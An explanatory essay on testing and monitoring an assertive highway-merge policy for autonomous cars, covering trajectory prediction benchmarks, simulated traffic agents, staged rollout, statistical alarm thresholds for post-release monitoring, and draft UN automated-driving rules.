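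Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether accuracy on recordings predicts good driving. They measured the errors of eight predictors, from a rule that everyone keeps a constant velocity to large neural networks, on recordings from a traffic simulator. They then used each predictor to drive a car in the same simulator, in 50 scenes per experiment, among simulated road users who reacted to the car. They used two planners, the simple RVO and the more sophisticated DESPOT, which allows for uncertainty. Their driving score combined speed, smoothness and how often the car came within a metre of someone.

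A predictor's error on recordings had no significant relation to its driving score. With DESPOT, predictors with larger errors tended to have higher driving scores, though this could have been chance. When Tran and colleagues measured each predictor's error while it was being used for driving, lower error was associated with better driving. They call the difference between the two settings the "dynamics gap", and calculate that it explains 77.0% of the mismatch between accuracy and driving with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT.

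These percentages come from correlation coefficients. If accuracy determined driving perfectly, the correlation between error and driving score would be −1. Judging from the published figures, measuring error during driving moved the correlation from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO, and from about +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. The percentages are not shares of a whole, because allowing predictors several guesses instead of one closed 70% of the mismatch with RVO by itself. With only eight predictors, a correlation of −0.51 could easily arise by chance. The study gives better evidence that accuracy on recordings can mislead than it does about how much of the problem is due to people's reactions.

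Computing time also affected the driving scores. When the simulation ran in real time, the constant-velocity rule had the best score, 0.753, while a neural network called HiVT scored 0.616. With thirty times as long to compute, HiVT also reached 0.753, and the constant-velocity rule scored 0.761. A merge into a two-second gap leaves little time for a slow predictor, and a test on recordings would not reveal the delay unless the team timed the predictor.

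Newer work, including a 2025 comparison by Bouzidi and colleagues, supports the main finding. However, Bouzidi and colleagues found that consistency between successive forecasts mattered, whereas Tran and colleagues found it only weakly related to driving performance. Wang and colleagues add that benchmarks usually give predictors perfect information about where everyone is, which a car's sensors cannot provide. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, an April 2026 survey by Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, concludes that displacement errors remain the dominant measure despite growing evidence that they are a poor guide to behaviour in simulation.

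### Log replay

Log replay puts the new policy into a recorded scene, where the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. The team can use it to check that the software detects a gap, computes a plan in time and steers smoothly. The results are most reliable when the car moves much as the recorded one did, which it doesn't in the assertive merge.

Suppose the car merges ten metres ahead of a driver who is travelling two metres per second faster. In the replay, the driver keeps that speed and hits the car five seconds later. A real driver could avoid the collision by slowing at 0.2 metres per second squared, which may require only easing off the accelerator slightly. The test would therefore record a crash in a merge that most drivers would barely notice.

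A replay test can also pass a dangerous merge. If the recorded driver was slowing for an exit, the gap opens in the replay however abruptly the autonomous car moves over. On the road, the next driver in the same position might be speeding up.

### Training and scoring reactive simulated agents

Reactive simulated agents can brake when the car moves over. The simplest follow a formula, such as the Intelligent Driver Model, which calculates a driver's acceleration from their speed, the gap ahead and the speed of the vehicle in front. Rahmani and colleagues find that widely used simulators still rely mainly on such rules or on log replay. If simulated drivers brake on time at every merge, the assertive policy will look safer than it is.

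Researchers can instead train agents on recorded traffic. In imitation learning, a neural network learns to choose the action that the recorded driver took in each situation. Small mistakes can lead the agent into situations missing from its training data, so researchers often continue training it on the results of its own driving. *RLFTSim* rewards agents for raising their score on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a standard test of realism.

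The challenge uses recordings of 9.1 seconds. As *TerraZero* (2026) describes, a model receives the first 1.1 seconds and simulates the other eight 32 times, for up to 128 road users at once. The score measures how probable the recorded behaviour is according to those 32 simulations. For example, if the recorded driver slows to a speed that only 8 of the 32 simulated drivers come close to, that speed gets a probability of roughly a quarter. For each kind of measurement, such as speed or distance to the nearest object, the challenge averages over time:

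$$m=\exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of the recorded value at step $t$. The overall score is a weighted average of these results. It covers how vehicles move, how they interact and whether they stay on the road. As *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) explains, collisions carry extra weight because they matter most for safety.

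The 2025 edition, which researchers were still using in July 2026, added running red lights to the measurements, according to *RLFTSim* (2026). *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports scores in that edition of 0.7855 for a model called SMART-R1, 0.7200 for one called VBD and 0.7145 for the paper's own model. SMART-R1 scored 0.92 on keeping to the road but only 0.49 on speed and acceleration. Even a perfect model would score below 1, because its simulations would include things the drivers could have done but didn't do in the recording. A score is therefore not the percentage of the time that a model is right.

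*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) reports that SUMO, an older rule-based simulator, scored 0.653 on the 2024 edition. This is hard to compare with the newer scores because they come from a different edition, but a model can evidently score well above zero without resembling human drivers very closely.

A higher score doesn't guarantee safer driving either. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a model trained on 52 days of human driving with agents that learned by driving among copies of themselves. The model trained on human driving scored 0.755, compared with 0.68 and 0.725 for the other agents, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks. If such agents surrounded the merging car, the team would have to work out which collisions were the car's fault and which came from flaws in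 the simulated drivers.

### What the realism score leaves out

For the assertive merge, the main problem with the score is that it compares simulated traffic with scenes in which no car merged that way. Simulated agents can reproduce those scenes well and still respond wrongly to the new policy. Rahmani and colleagues distinguish matching the statistics of real traffic from reacting plausibly when the robot does something else, and say researchers have not agreed which of these "realistic" means.

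The old car's choices can also bias the agents. In the earlier merging example, drivers made room in 94% of logged merges, but only 70% would have done so if the car had merged in front of everyone. An agent that imitates the logs may learn the 94% figure. Rahmani and colleagues suggest deployments that deliberately probe how people respond, which would give researchers better data on how often drivers overall would make room.

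Rare late reactions are another weak point. Most drivers will brake in time when a car merges assertively in front of them, so the crash rate of such merges depends largely on the few who brake late. Rahmani and colleagues discuss psychological models that can reproduce both the average response and the occasional very late one. In these models, a driver gathers evidence, such as how fast the car ahead appears to grow, until there is enough to act on.

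Teams can partly compensate by testing the policy against several kinds of agent. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses rule-based drivers, learned drivers, and drivers set to be cautious or aggressive. The aggressive drivers tended to drive faster and overtake more, but neither the cautious nor the aggressive drivers always behaved as intended. A team using such agents should therefore measure how often the aggressive drivers close the gap on a merging car.

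None of this makes the agents adapt. Each agent receives only 1.1 seconds of history, so its input cannot show that the same car pushed in front of it yesterday. Its range of responses is the same for the first merge as for the hundredth, unless the researchers retrain it on newer behaviour.

Rahmani and colleagues use "co-adaptation" to mean that human drivers and automated cars change in response to each other. They find that surprisingly few methods model it. Most either treat every vehicle as human-driven or concentrate on the automated car's plans and ignore how people adapt to it. This finding is an informed judgement rather than a count, because the survey selected 7 to 15 representative papers for each type of method. The unified framework of Sagheb and colleagues does model co-adaptation, but its simulations and experiments involved only one or two people at a time. To model co-adaptation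 in traffic, researchers would need to follow drivers as automated cars became more common, and Rahmani and colleagues say that such data "currently do not exist at scale".

Without those data, a team can still estimate how much adaptation its policy could tolerate. Suppose simulated drivers refuse to make room in 5% of merges, and the car fails to back out in time in one in 200 of those. That is 25 failures in 100,000 merges. If drivers learned to close the gap and refused in 25% of merges, the same software would fail 125 times. The simulation cannot show whether refusals will rise that far, but it gives the team a refusal rate to watch for after release.

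### People in driving simulators

A driving simulator lets the team observe how real people react to the new policy without putting them in danger. Scarì and colleagues, whose merging experiment appeared earlier, recommend measuring more than collisions. They also recorded who went first, which collision counts would not show. When participants were on the slip road, how often they merged ahead differed significantly depending on whether the other car was automated or driven by a person.

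Most such tests are too short to show adaptation. According to Scarì and colleagues, the original test of the controller they used had only eight participants. One of the most comprehensive studies they found had 24 participants, but each met the automated car in only three trials. A team testing the assertive merge could bring the same people back over several weeks, while one group meets only the old version. The team should record whether drivers who made room at first later speed up to close the gap, as participants learned to do in the 36 simulated drives.

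Even a large simulator study cannot measure the rate of rare collisions. If a team sees none in 800 independent merges, it can rule out a collision rate above about 0.37% with 95% confidence. In a fleet that merges 5,000 times a week, that rate would mean about 19 collisions a week. People may also take more risks in a simulator because a crash can't hurt them, or drive more politely because researchers are watching.

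### Releasing the new version in stages

After these tests, the company can put the new version in a few cars and add more only if the results are acceptable. If it assigns the old and new versions to cars at random on the same roads, it can compare how drivers react to each. This comparison involves real drivers and consequences, which the earlier tests lacked.

However, a small release tells the team little about how people will adapt to the new version. If it runs in 2% of the company's cars, a commuter who meets one of those cars every working day will meet the new version about once in ten weeks. That gives people little chance to learn to block its merge, so the absence of blocking during a small release is weak evidence that they won't learn to do it after the company expands the release.

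To test whether drivers adapt to the new version, the company could install it in all its cars in one district while similar districts keep the old one. The same commuter would then encounter the assertive merge 50 times in ten weeks. The cars in that district would need stricter limits on when they may merge, because any fault would affect more people. A successful first week would not be enough to justify expanding, because drivers may give way at first and stop once they have worked out what the car is doing.

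The number of encounters will also grow after the trial. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* cites International Energy Agency figures of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, and a forecast of 700,000 to three million in 40 to 80 major cities by 2035. Drivers who see a robotaxi once a month today may later see several on every journey, so a team cannot assume that the results of an early trial will last.

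### What to monitor after release

The team should choose its measures before release, so that it has a baseline and can't pick whichever results look best. For the assertive merge, these would cover most of the likely problems:

| Measure | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the driver behind stayed within the predicted region, and the region's size | Coverage can stay on target because the regions have grown |
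| Accepted gaps | The gaps that people accept and reject when moving in front of the car | Gaps can shrink because traffic is denser |
| Hard braking | Braking above 3 m/s² by the car or the driver behind | It can fall because the car abandons more merges |
| Rear-end strikes | Every contact from behind, however minor | Strikes are too rare to show a change quickly |
| Cut-ins | How many there are per 100 km, and their speed and position | They can rise because the car leaves more room ahead |

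The team should also record whether the driver behind widens or closes the gap each time the car tries to merge, and how often the car abandons the merge. If drivers learn to block the car, these measures may change before coverage or the number of collisions does.

Each measure needs to be split by policy version, by place and by drivers' exposure to the cars' assertive merges. Splitting by version shows whether the update matters, and splitting by place keeps a move to busier roads from being mistaken for a change in drivers. Exposure is harder to record because the company seldom knows who is driving the other cars. It could instead count the assertive merges its cars have made on each stretch of road since the release. If drivers are adapting, their behaviour should change most where that count is highest.

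The control group for measuring people's reactions to the new version has to be cars that keep the old version on the same streets, while measuring adaptation requires districts where every car keeps the old version.

### Working out an alarm

Suppose each week the team compares 5,000 merges by cars running the new version with 5,000 by cars running the old one, assigned at random on the same roads. With the old version, the driver behind brakes hard in 2% of merges, or about 100 a week. The team wants an alarm that goes off when the new version causes more hard braking and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each week.

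Random variation means the two rates will differ a little even if the versions are equally good. If $p$ is the usual rate and $n$ the number of merges per version, the alarm threshold is

$$c = 2.33\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The factor is 2.33 because a normally distributed variable exceeds its mean by at least 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. With $p=0.02$ and $n=5{,}000$, $c$ is 0.65 percentage points, so the alarm goes off when the new version has at least 33 more cases of hard braking than the old one.

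If the true rate with the new version is 3%, the alarm has about an 87% chance of going off in any week. If the rate is only 2.5%, the chance is about 30% in one week and 77% within four weeks. A first week without an alarm is therefore weak evidence against a rate of 2.5%.

Repeated checks also produce false alarms. A single measure with a 1% weekly false alarm rate has a 41% chance of producing at least one in a year. If the team watches five measures in 20 districts, it makes 100 comparisons a week and should expect about one false alarm every week. The team could wait for the next week's data to confirm an alarm, which reduces the chance of a false alarm to 1 in 10,000 for each comparison over any given pair of weeks. A real rise from 2% to 3% would then trigger both alarms about 75% of the time. If an alarm concerns something that could injure people, the team should pause the new version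 while it waits for the second week's data.

The calculation assumes that merges are independent, but many may come from the same junctions or the same traffic jam. If this doubles the variance, the false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 5%. The team can check the rate by splitting cars that all run the old version into two groups and measuring how often the alarm goes off.

Detecting a change in the rate of rear-end strikes would take far more data. If one occurs in every 100,000 merges, the old version's 5,000 merges a week would produce about one every 20 weeks. The team would need about seven years to have an 80% chance of confirming that the rate had doubled, even if it accepted a 5% false-alarm rate. It should investigate every strike individually and use hard braking as an earlier but less direct sign of danger.

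To look for adaptation, the team has to compare trends between districts. Suppose that over three months, the share of drivers who close the gap rises from 10% to 18% in five districts with the new version, and from 10% to 11% in five that kept the old one. The effective sample size is ten districts, even if they contain thousands of merges. If the change normally varies between districts with a standard deviation of two points, the difference between the two groups' average rises has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the observed difference of seven points is unlikely to be due to chance.

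### When to widen margins, roll back or retrain

If coverage falls below its target but hard braking and the drivers' other behaviour have not changed, the predictor may be underestimating ordinary variation. The team can widen the margin while it investigates. In the merging example, the team might require a gap of two and a half seconds instead of two and then check coverage again.

If hard braking rises with the new version but not with the old one on the same streets, the company should go back to the old version without waiting to understand the cause. Because the versions were assigned at random, the update is the likely explanation, and collecting more data would mean more drivers having to brake hard.

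Going back to the old software does not restore people's old habits. Rahmani and colleagues describe research finding that people's trust in automation recovers slowly after failures. A driver the car has cut off may keep a longer distance for months, or may have learned to close the gap. The old version's margins predate this experience, so the team should start with wider ones and recalibrate them.

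Retraining makes more sense when forecasts are wrong in a consistent direction and people's behaviour has settled. If errors have risen equally in districts running the old version and districts running the new one, the cause is probably outside the update, such as new roadworks, and the team can retrain on recent logs. If drivers close the gap more often only where the car merges assertively, retraining would teach the predictor to expect closed gaps without changing the merging that causes them. The team should first make the merge less assertive and see whether the trend stops.

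### What the rules require

International rules on monitoring are close to taking effect. In June 2026, the United Nations forum for vehicle regulations voted for its first global rules on fully automated driving. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers would have to audit how they manage safety throughout a system's life, show that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and continuously monitor and report its performance after deployment. According to The Korea Herald, vehicles would also have to record and store safety-relevant data.

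The vote did not make these rules binding. In its official notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) calls the text a draft and gives countries six months to object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. The draft becomes a regulation unless more than a fifth of the countries in the 1958 agreement on vehicle rules object. The Korea Herald reports that the United States, Canada and China voted for the same requirements under a separate 1998 agreement. That agreement does not oblige countries to recognise each other's approvals.

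Monitoring is central to the new approach. A co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe) and monitoring in service, according to an official meeting report quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. How companies should do this monitoring was still under discussion in May, when a working-group document summarised by GlobalAutoRegs listed its practical implementation as a topic.

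UN News says this monitoring is meant to assess the real-world performance of automated vehicles. A company could report that its cars merge successfully and rarely crash without reporting that drivers increasingly close gaps on them. The team would have to check the detailed UN text, the EU's rules, US federal crash reporting rules, California's rules and UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, before relying on any of them to cover such changes. A company can measure the changes even if no rule or standard requires it, because its cars already record the drivers around them.
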